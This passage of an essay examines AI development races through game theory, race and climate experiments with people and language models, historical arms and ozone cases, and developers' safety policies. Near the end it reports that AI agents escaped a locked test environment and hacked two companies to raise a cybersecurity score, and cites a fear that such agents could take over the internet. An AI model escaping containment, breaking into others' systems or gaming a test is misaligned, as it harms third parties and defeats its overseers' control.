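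Nobody can measure the disaster rate in the same way, because the disaster has not happened. How the rate changes may also matter. In one extension of *Racing to Ruin*, a technology that has passed a dangerous point leaves a permanent risk even after everyone stops. A firm then stops only if going further would raise that risk quickly enough, so a high but steady risk does not end the race. Firms that already expect a disaster also have less future profit to protect, and may accept more danger than firms that feel safe.

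Developers have to rely on estimates of what their rivals are doing. Better monitoring would not slow down a firm that thinks the danger is small, though evidence about the danger might.

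## How people and language models behave in race experiments

Researchers use race models to calculate what players would do if they knew the payoffs and chose rationally. They can also pay people to play such a race and observe their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran an online experiment of this kind in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Each participant played a company racing one other company.

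### The payoffs of a small race

In every round, both participants chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a participant's company one step forward, and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more that round. Each company earned 1 if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe company earned 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the expected length of a race was nine rounds. At the end, the company that had gone further won a prize of 100, or the two split it if they were level.

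At the end, a company that won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. A company that lost the race had no risk of a setback.

In a nine-round race, two companies that always choose Safe get 59 each, which is half the prize plus 1 per round. The table shows what a company can expect from other ways of playing.

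| Maximum risk | Always Unsafe, rival always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe once, rival always Safe | Both Unsafe once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 61.2 | 109.2 | 59.3 |
| 60% | 48.6 | 27.2 | 103.0 | 56.0 |
| 90% | 12.2 | 6.8 | 99.4 | 54.0 |

At the two higher risks, a company that always chooses Unsafe gets less than 59, even if its rival never chooses it. A company that chooses Unsafe just once does far better. It wins by half a step, and when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, it has only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, so it can expect about 99, while its rival gets 8.6.

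If each company could choose Unsafe at most once, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma at the two higher risks. Each company would do better by choosing it once, whatever its rival did, so both would choose it and end up with 54 or 56 instead of 59.

A rival that copies the other company's last move takes away most of this gain, because a single Unsafe choice then leads to a tie. But the race may end before the rival can respond. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a company that waits until the fifth round and then chooses Unsafe once can expect about 61 against such a rival, still slightly more than 59.

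### What the participants did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for research volunteers. Their main regressions cover the 2,888 decisions that 338 of these people made after the first round. On average, participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent.

Suppose two companies each choose Unsafe in five of nine rounds, which is close to this average, and tie. Their expected payoff is 43 each if the maximum risk is 60 per cent and 32 each if it is 90 per cent. Both would have preferred the 59 from joint safety, so for evenly matched players the result is unwanted in the strict sense. If the maximum risk is 10 per cent, they can expect 60 each, slightly more than from joint safety.

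Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and they expected a person's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to influence how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. After seeing these first results, they added a condition with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, and people chose Unsafe more often in that condition.

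The study's best-known findings come from exploratory analysis, which is more likely to turn up patterns due to chance. In the clearest one, for a participant who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. In a second model, which gives each pair its own baseline, the ratio falls to about 1.3 and is no longer quite statistically significant. The second model may understate the effect because the pairs were random, so partners who played alike had probably been reacting to each other from the start.

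The evidence on the effect of falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. When both companies had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the model leaves out first-round choices. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, a larger lead was associated with slightly higher odds of choosing Unsafe again. The effect of position is also hard to separate from that of past behaviour, because companies get ahead by choosing Unsafe. Participants who chose Unsafe in the first round were somewhat more likely to do so later, but this association also weakens when the model includes the other variables.

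The reaction to rivals matters most for the theory. Participants were more likely to choose Safe after a rival had done so. This looks more like behaviour in a stag hunt than unconditional racing, and it suggests that caution can spread in the same way as recklessness.

The stakes were small. The prize of 100 was worth £2. Choosing Unsafe once against a rival who always chose Safe raised a player's expected earnings by about 80 pence to £1, depending on the maximum risk.

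A more serious limitation is that each company risked only its own earnings, whereas in models such as Gan's a catastrophe hits every laboratory. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a company facing a rival that always chooses Unsafe can earn 16.6 without any risk by staying half a step behind, but can expect only 6.8 if it stays level. If a single setback, still with a 90 per cent chance, wiped out both companies, staying behind would be worth 1.7 and staying level 6.8, so the company would do better to match its rival. This is a small-scale version of Tan's cancellation effect, and the experiment did not test how people respond to it.

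### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same race with seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. They compared the first five rounds with the human data, then worked out which feature of the race best predicted each player's later choices.

| Player | Unsafe choices, first five rounds | Best predictor of later choices |
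|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Distance ahead or behind |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano resembles people in its average play but differs in its individual moves. The rival's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the predictive weight for people and only 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. Pham and colleagues also identified eleven common patterns among all the players' opening sequences. People used all eleven, while about half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none of them.

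GPT-5-nano and Claude Sonnet 5 also have similar averages. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 12 to 15 per cent of the time whatever the maximum risk and hardly responded to its rival, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 responded to its rival more than to anything else. Claude Opus 5's average of 33 per cent is the most misleading, because it chose Unsafe almost always when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. This is close to the best policy for two copies of the same player, since they do slightly better by both choosing Unsafe than by both playing safe when the risk is 10 per cent, and far worse when it is 90 per cent. People adjusted to the risk much less than Claude Opus 5 did.

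A model can choose a legal move without understanding the game, so Pham and colleagues tested comprehension separately. They put 685 questions to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is not one of the seven. It was right 97 per cent of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22 per cent when updating the state of the race after a move and 17 per cent when calculating expected payoffs. They did not give the seven models this test, so a low rate of Unsafe choices from one of them could reflect a judgement about risk or a habit of picking the option called "Safe".

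When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker instead of as very cautious, the models' share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's measured appetite for risk barely predicted their choices.

The number of players may also matter. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 84 per cent of the time in races of three. But those races also had different payoffs and longer prompts, so it is unclear whether the extra rival caused the increase.

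### When everyone shares the loss

Experiments on climate change include the shared loss that the race experiment left out, but they have no prize for coming first. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the standard design. Six players start with €40 each and can pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches €120, they keep what they have left. If it falls short, they lose everything with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the experiment.

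A player who pays a fair share keeps €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody pays, each player can expect to keep €36 at a 10 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €4 at 90 per cent. So failure is clearly unwanted only at 90 per cent. At that risk, the game is a stag hunt, because a player who drops out of a group exactly on target gives up €20 for an expected €4. Even so, in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study with the same design, only about half of the groups at 90 per cent reached the target.

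Players in that design could not communicate. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), groups of ten could propose a target and make non-binding pledges before contributing. Each of the 400 students could buy ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, and each member lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. In some groups the size of the loss was uncertain, in others the number of chips needed was uncertain, and in others both were.

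| Chips needed | Loss per player | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 | €10–20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| 100–200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Cooperation did not suffer when players didn't know how bad the catastrophe would be, but it collapsed when they didn't know how many chips the group had to buy to prevent it. The payoffs explain why. With a known threshold, a fair share of 15 chips costs €6. A player who buys none saves €6 but brings on a €15 loss, so the game is a stag hunt. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer, plus the 5 cents that every chip pays. An expensive chip costs €1, so a player loses money by buying it even though it is worth €2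 to the group. The game has become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player would get €30 if everyone bought every chip and €16 if nobody bought any.

Players also broke their pledges more often when they didn't know the threshold. About four in five contributed less than they had pledged, compared with 2 per cent when the threshold was known.

By the same arithmetic, an expensive chip returns more than it costs once the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested whether behaviour changes at such a dividing line. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports that in that experiment no group avoided catastrophe when the range was 20 or 30 chips wide, but 40 per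 cent of groups did when it was 10 chips wide.

Hurlstone and colleagues ran a version with 240 people in groups of six, using Milinski's ten rounds and adding pledges. They counted how many groups paid in $120, which was either the known threshold or the average of the possible thresholds.

| What the group knew about the threshold | Groups that paid in at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | 90% |
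| Between $0 and $240 | 30% |
| The same, narrowed halfway to $84–156 | 40% |
| The same, narrowed halfway to $108–132 | 70% |

Uncertainty clearly did harm here too, but less. Groups with the widest range still paid in $101 on average, compared with $119 when the threshold was known. The harm may have been milder because players saw one another's contributions after every round, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's players contributed only once. The benefit of the precise warning is less certain, because with ten groups in each condition the rise from 30 to 70 per cent could be due to chance. Only 20 per cent of the groups that got this warning paid in the $132 that would have made them safe.

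The argument that shared danger makes restraint rational is strongest when everyone knows where the danger starts, but no AI developer knows at what level of capability a system would become catastrophic. In Polborn's race model, too, catastrophe begins at an unknown point. Developers who agreed that a disaster would be terrible could still each decide that one more small step was unlikely to cause it. In the laboratory experiments, a rough estimate of the danger point did little to stop this, so safety research might have to locate that point quite precisely before it changed anyone's incentives.

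Language models behave very differently from people in these games. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five models play Milinski's game at eleven levels of risk. Four contributed roughly a fair share at every risk above zero, including low risks at which the whole group would have done better to contribute nothing. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk. When asked separately, several correctly said which choice would earn more, but they kept contributing as before.

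Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was one of the steady contributors in the shared-loss game, but it chose Unsafe in most rounds of the race. Someone who had seen only one of the games would think it public-spirited or reckless, depending on which game it was.

### From volunteers to organisations

Experimenters fix the payoffs and tell every participant what they are. If a group in Milinski's game fails at 90 per cent risk, the failure can't be explained by hidden odds or by a secret preference for the result. In real races, both explanations are always possible. The experiments therefore establish that ordinary people who know the rules can reach a result they all dislike, even without pressure from shareholders, ideology or national rivalry.

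These experiments don't show how often an organisation would make the same choices. A laboratory takes months over a decision that a volunteer makes in under two minutes, and it can consult lawyers and engineers, who may make it more cautious or may just supply better arguments for going ahead. Its leaders, unlike the volunteers, also reached their positions partly by taking risks. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, came a little closer to real negotiations by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three, but a group of three volunteers is still very different from a government.

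Differences between conditions are more informative than the rates themselves. The 56 per cent rate of Unsafe choices is weak evidence about any AI company. The sharp fall in cooperation when the threshold became uncertain is more useful, because the payoffs predict it and two research teams have found it with different designs. The response to a rival's last move also fits the theory, but it needs a preregistered test.

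None of these experiments combines a prize for coming first with a catastrophe that hits everyone, which is the case the race models disagree about. Researchers could test this case by changing one rule of Fernández Domingos and Han's race, so that a winner's setback also wiped out the loser. They could then hide the point where the danger begins, let players inspect each other, or have teams of managers play for larger sums.

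The experiments with language models may become more directly relevant if organisations let such models make decisions for them. The models' behaviour would depend heavily on their instructions, and good conduct among copies of one model would be weak evidence of how that model would treat others. When Huynh and colleagues put different models in the same group, one model that stopped contributing in the last round often caused the group to miss its target if the other members each contributed exactly their fair share.

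## What earlier technologies show

Governments, firms and scientists have made choices like those in the experiments with far more at stake, but historians have to infer the payoffs from what these actors said and did. Nuclear weapons, biological weapons, ozone-depleting chemicals and early genetic engineering make a useful comparison because some actors raced, some held back, and one promised to hold back but cheated.

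### Nuclear weapons

The US nuclear stockpile peaked in the late 1960s at more than 31,000 warheads. The Soviet stockpile peaked in the mid-1980s at more than 40,000, according to the data site Voronoi (2026). Political leaders made the main decisions, partly on the advice of armed services whose budgets depended on how large the threat looked.

For several years, American leaders relied on badly mistaken estimates, and many feared a "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a secret memorandum, lists American agencies' predictions from a year earlier of how many of these missiles the Soviet Union would have ready on launchers.

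| Who made the forecast | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

By September 1961, the agencies' joint estimate was only 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). The same document shows that the Air Force's intelligence chief still thought there were about 50, partly because he took the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy as a sign of a substantial missile force. But a government with few missiles also has a reason to sound threatening.

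A historical essay by the CIA (1975) attributes the dispute to a lack of information that lasted until late 1961, when spies, intercepted messages and photographs filled the gap. That is only part of the explanation, because British analysts had made more accurate estimates of the same missiles from much the same raw intelligence.

The false belief cannot have been the only cause of the build-up. According to Military Wiki, the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said as early as February 1961 that there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build these missiles. The American stockpile still grew for most of the decade, though some of that growth came from weapons already on order.

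The American and Soviet nuclear arsenals did not simply follow each other. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, rejects the idea that American decisions set off a spiral of action and reaction. The totals give this view some support, since the Soviet arsenal kept growing for more than fifteen years after the American one had peaked. But in the 1970s the United States was fitting several warheads to each long-range missile while retiring older short-range weapons, so Soviet planners could see a growing threat even as the American total shrank.

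Scholars also disagree about whether the leaders wanted the result. On the traditional account they did not, because both superpowers were in a prisoner's dilemma. If the game was deadlock, as we would suspect from Oye's rule of thumb, they did want it. In *The Nuclear Arms Race*, the psychologist Scott Plous (1993) accepts that both sides' preferences resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, but argues that a third account, a "perceptual dilemma", fits the later years better. In a perceptual dilemma, each side likes joint reductions best but believes that the other would rather arm alone.

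In the payoff tables used earlier, each side has the preferences of the stag hunt and thinks its rival has those of the prisoner's dilemma. It therefore expects the rival to arm whatever happens, and arms too, because that gives it 2 instead of 1. Each ends up with 2 when both could have had 4. This mistake is about what the rival wants, so satellite photographs can't correct it as they could in the missile gap.

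The evidence for this account is stronger on the American side. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) surveyed United States senators but had to use stand-ins for the Soviet elite. He also had to add public declarations from both countries, in which politicians have reasons to sound more peaceful than they are. MacKenzie's account of missile designers who were mostly trying to get the job done also raises the possibility that nobody was weighing the build-up as a whole.

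The absence of a nuclear war also cannot show that the build-up was worth its risks. If the chance of war had been 1 per cent a year, the superpowers would still have had a 67 per cent chance of avoiding war for forty years.

Treaties began to limit long-range missiles in 1972, when satellites could already count launchers, and a 1987 treaty added on-site inspections. The deepest cuts came after the Cold War ended and each side had less to fear from the other, so it is hard to say how much the treaties achieved by themselves. The world total has fallen from more than 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to 12,187 at the start of 2026, according to L'Orient Today's *monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026). But SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, says the total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. The number available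 for use rose by 141 in the latest yearly count, to 9,745. *Nuclear Arsenal of the United States* reports that New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, has expired without a replacement.

### Biological weapons

In November 1969 the United States announced that it would end its offensive biological weapons programme, without waiting for other countries to do the same. Britain, which had already ended its own, proposed a treaty to ban such weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the treaty until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that the two governments dropped the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972, forbids member countries to develop, produce or stockpile these weapons, but it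 still has no formal means of checking that they comply.

At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. Scientists were to use the new techniques of molecular genetics to make germs deadlier, hardier and more resistant to antibiotics. The programme grew to 40 to 50 facilities, including seven or eight plants that could together have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest and most sophisticated such programme ever undertaken.

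The Soviet leaders may have thought their own cheating was a response to American cheating. After the 1969 announcement, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence, falsely, that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. Officials in Washington ended the deception only in mid-1971. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the story had not affected the decision. He also found no mention of it in Central Committee documents, but these date from 1986 onwards, so they are weak evidence of what leaders believed in 1971.

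It is unclear what the Soviet Union hoped to gain. Leitenberg found no evidence that it could deliver the weapons to the American mainland outside Alaska, so the likely targets were Europe and China. A weapon that has to stay secret is also of little use as a deterrent. The country may not have acted as a single decision-maker, since a small group of scientists, generals and industrial officials kept the programme going, and military officials habitually lied to the Politburo about it.

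The American side is easier to classify. In October 1989 the head of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain and described the programme. The United States did not restart its own, but joined Britain in pressing Soviet leaders to close theirs, on as many as fifteen occasions in little over a year. The United States seems to have been better off holding back whatever its rival did, since it gave up little while it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The outcome resembles the Subversion world in Roussel and colleagues' model, where one side holds back and the other takes advantage. If Soviet leaders preferred this outcome to joint restraint, it was not unwanted in the strict sense.

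Nearly eighteen years passed between the Soviet decision and the defection, and during that time a threat to retaliate against cheating could have had little effect. Inspections might have shortened the delay, but they would have been harder than counting missile launchers, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons.

In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and promised to abolish it. Russia agreed to open its military biological sites, but the talks on access ended in 1996, and three of the sites were still closed in 2014, according to Leitenberg.

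### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use. American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs in most sprays. Many European governments thought the evidence too speculative to justify the cost. Britain, where one of the largest producers was based, was especially reluctant to act.

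Nine years after the American ban, countries agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. Macmillan's *International Agreements on the Environment*, a textbook outline, presents the treaty as the solution to a prisoner's dilemma. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein disagrees in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), basing his argument on what American officials at the time expected the United States to gain, in billions of 1985 dollars.

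| | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The US makes the cuts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| All members make the cuts | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

The United States could expect about 65 dollars in benefits for each dollar it spent, even if no other country acted, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would have lost by cutting alone. Sunstein accepts that the Environmental Protection Agency, which made the estimate, may have had an interest in a favourable answer. But acting alone would still have been worthwhile if the agency had overstated the benefits fiftyfold. The table omits the case in which the United States carries on while everyone else cuts. That would have saved it 21 billion dollars, but its use was so large that it would also have gone on harming its own citizens, so it is hard to see how free riding could have left it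 better off.

According to the summary printed with a reprint of Sunstein (2008), Daniel Magraw objected that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable and that governments have other motives. Both points are fair, but a moral reason to cut emissions would make a prisoner's dilemma even less likely.

The United States still needed other countries, because acting alone would only postpone the damage. Officials expected the world to lose 50 per cent of its ozone by 2100 without controls, 49 per cent if the United States acted alone, and 1.2 per cent under the treaty. Some of the other countries had weaker reasons to act. The European Community wanted only a freeze at first. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used more than 90 per cent of its CFCs. The treaty therefore gave developing countries ten extra years and set up a fund, initially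 of 400 million dollars, to help them.

The treaty also made staying out expensive. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later restrict imports of products containing them. A non-member could avoid the import bans by proving that it followed the rules, so the penalty depended on what a country did rather than whether it had signed.

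Trade measures of this kind become stronger as more countries join. Suppose a country saves 10 by continuing to use CFCs but loses 0.2 in trade with each member of the treaty. It does better outside while there are fewer than 50 members, and better inside once there are more. A country that would otherwise free-ride is then in something like a stag hunt. Every country eventually joined the treaty, as WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) notes.

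Commercial interests helped too. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, at first dismissed their link with ozone depletion as speculation, but began supporting international limits in 1986 as it made progress on substitutes. It wanted as many countries as possible to join, so that rivals could not move production to places outside the treaty. European officials suspected that American firms had developed their substitutes in secret.

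Some producers still cheated. Worldwide production of one of the chemicals, CFC-11, was supposed to have ended by 2010, but emissions rose between 2012 and 2017. Scientists detected the rise in the air, without needing access to any factory. Emissions then fell sharply from 2018 to 2019, according to NOAA (2021), the American agency that monitors the atmosphere. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, traced new production to eastern China and suggest that industry and government there acted once the scientists had reported it. But NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) warns that, because of large gaps in monitoring, it is unclear whether all the unexpected emissions have stopped.

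The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over the Antarctic. The 2026 Antarctic hole was the seventh largest since satellite records began in 1979, but the Ozone Secretariat attributes this mainly to unusually strong polar winds. A more lasting problem is the treaty's exemption for chemicals that manufacturers use to make other products. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that emissions of these chemicals are slowing the recovery.

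### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some of them feared that bacteria carrying genes for cancer or drug resistance might escape from a laboratory. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg met seven colleagues at MIT, and in July they published a letter in *Science* asking researchers to postpone certain experiments until an international conference could assess the danger. Many scientists protested, and the pause was voluntary, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as universally observed.

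About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They agreed that recombinant DNA work could resume if each experiment had suitable containment. This could be physical, such as a sealed room, or biological, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) presented the conclusions that June.

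Fairly few laboratories could do the experiments, and keeping to the pause delayed them by about seven months. Breaking it would have been hard to hide, because scientists compete mainly for credit and have to publish to get it. Journals and funding agencies would also have known who had ignored the request. Fear for their own safety was another reason to comply, since the scientists working at the bench would probably have been the first infected by anything dangerous.

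The prospect of profit was already beginning to change these incentives. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how one early experiment alarmed scientists and encouraged entrepreneurs. Stanford University applied for a patent on gene cloning in November 1974, while the pause was still in force. Had the pause been proposed a few years later, firms with investors and trade secrets might have been much less willing to wait for a conference.

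It is uncertain whether the pause prevented anything. The accidents scientists had feared did not happen after work resumed, either because the containment worked or because the danger had been small from the start. The American authorities soon relaxed their rules.

Some laboratories may also not have observed the pause. NDU Press (2016) dates the second generation of the Soviet weapons programme, which relied on genetic engineering, to about 1972. Nobody at Asilomar could have known whether the programme's secret laboratories had stopped work. The pause held among scientists who published their results, the only ones whose conduct anyone could check.

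### What went with restraint

| | Main choosers | Could others see what they did? | Gain from racing alone | Who would be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Two superpowers | Much better from 1961 | Possibly military dominance | Both sides, if war came |
| Biological weapons | Two superpowers | Hardly at all | Small for the US, unclear for the USSR | Mainly the enemy |
| CFCs | A few large producers, then every country | Yes, after a few years | Small once substitutes existed | Everyone, including the producers' own citizens |
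| Recombinant DNA | A small group of laboratories | Yes, if scientists published | A few months' lead | Laboratory workers first, then perhaps the public |

The number of parties involved does not reliably distinguish the cases that ended badly from those that ended well. Two superpowers produced the largest arms build-up, while nearly two hundred countries now belong to the Montreal Protocol. But a few large producers of ozone-depleting chemicals mattered most when that treaty began, and the United States made deep cuts in these chemicals before anyone required it to. This is similar to Olson's expectation that the largest member of a group would carry more than its share.

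Being able to see what others were doing helped parties to the Montreal Protocol catch a violation, and the lack of such visibility let the Soviet Union break the Biological Weapons Convention for years. But visibility did not remove the motive for an arms race. American and Soviet leaders could see each other's missiles fairly well from the early 1960s, and both arsenals kept growing. A country may even build a weapon because it sees a rival building one.

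The size of the potential gain fits the cases better. Restraint came most easily when the choosers gave up little, because they had a substitute for CFCs, nuclear weapons in place of biological ones, or only a few months to wait. This agrees with the inequality in RAND's model, where a smaller gain from coming first makes a prisoner's dilemma less likely. It also mattered who would be harmed and how. CFCs threatened the citizens of the countries that made them even if nobody intended harm, whereas nuclear warheads would cause a catastrophe only if someone used them or set them off by mistake.

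The effects of these differences are hard to separate, because the cases with a small prize were also the ones in which cheating tended to be visible. None of the four cases combines a prize as large as military dominance with a danger that comes from building the technology at all. People fear that combination in advanced AI, so neither the nuclear build-up nor the success of the Montreal Protocol is a close precedent.

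### Technologies that nobody remembers

Four cases are too few to show how often rivals manage to hold back. If we count CFCs and recombinant DNA as restraint and the two kinds of weapons as failures, rivals held back in two cases out of four. Even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 93 per cent. These cases are also far from random, because writers discuss them for their fame.

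Races and treaties are documented and commemorated, while a project that engineers drop after a few meetings leaves few records. Counting only famous cases therefore probably makes restraint look rarer than it is. It could also make restraint look more deliberate than it usually is, because many forgotten projects ended when they proved too expensive or did not work, and nobody had to give up anything valuable.

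Some abandoned projects also come back. The United States spent years developing a nuclear-powered cruise missile before cancelling it in 1964, and Russia is developing one now.

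## What AI developers have said and done about slowing down

AI developers publish safety policies that describe when they would slow down or stop, and some of these policies depend on what rivals do. In 2026 several developers also called for a slower pace, and two of them interrupted or postponed their own work. These statements and actions are the best available evidence about which game-theoretic model, if any, describes the developers' situation.

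### Policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version of 15 April 2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at the High level without sufficient safeguards, and to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. An AI system can reach the Critical level by speeding up AI research so much that, for several months, each new generation of models takes a fifth as long to develop as it did in 2024.

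When OpenAI announced this version, it added that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, disclose the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. The clause drew criticism at the time (Fortune, 2025).

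The clause makes more sense for some dangers than for others. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon will use the least protected model, so OpenAI's safeguards prevent less once a rival has released a model with weaker ones. This resembles the cancellation in Tan's model. But if the danger is that developers lose control of their systems, each new system can add to it. Two systems with independent 5 per cent risks have a combined risk of almost 10 per cent, so a rival's carelessness is no reason for OpenAI to be less careful.

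Anthropic originally committed to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures, according to PC Gamer. It had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including if other developers did not make similar commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the pledge. It begins with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which remained in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) in July.

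Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself without regulators' help.

If these explanations are sincere, they rule out a harmony game but fit a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and deadlock equally well.

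### The calls of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training its models, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026).

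A week later, employees of the leading developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported over 1,200 the next day. The signatories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case it became necessary, a much smaller request than asking anyone to slow down.

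By September Amodei thought slowing down was necessary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those in the July breach could take over the entire internet. He proposed that developers give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access, since the other steps depend on other companies and governments. Amodei also suggested limited exemptions from competition law so that rivals could cooperate on safety (NDTV Profit, *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*).

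Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI backed the general direction.

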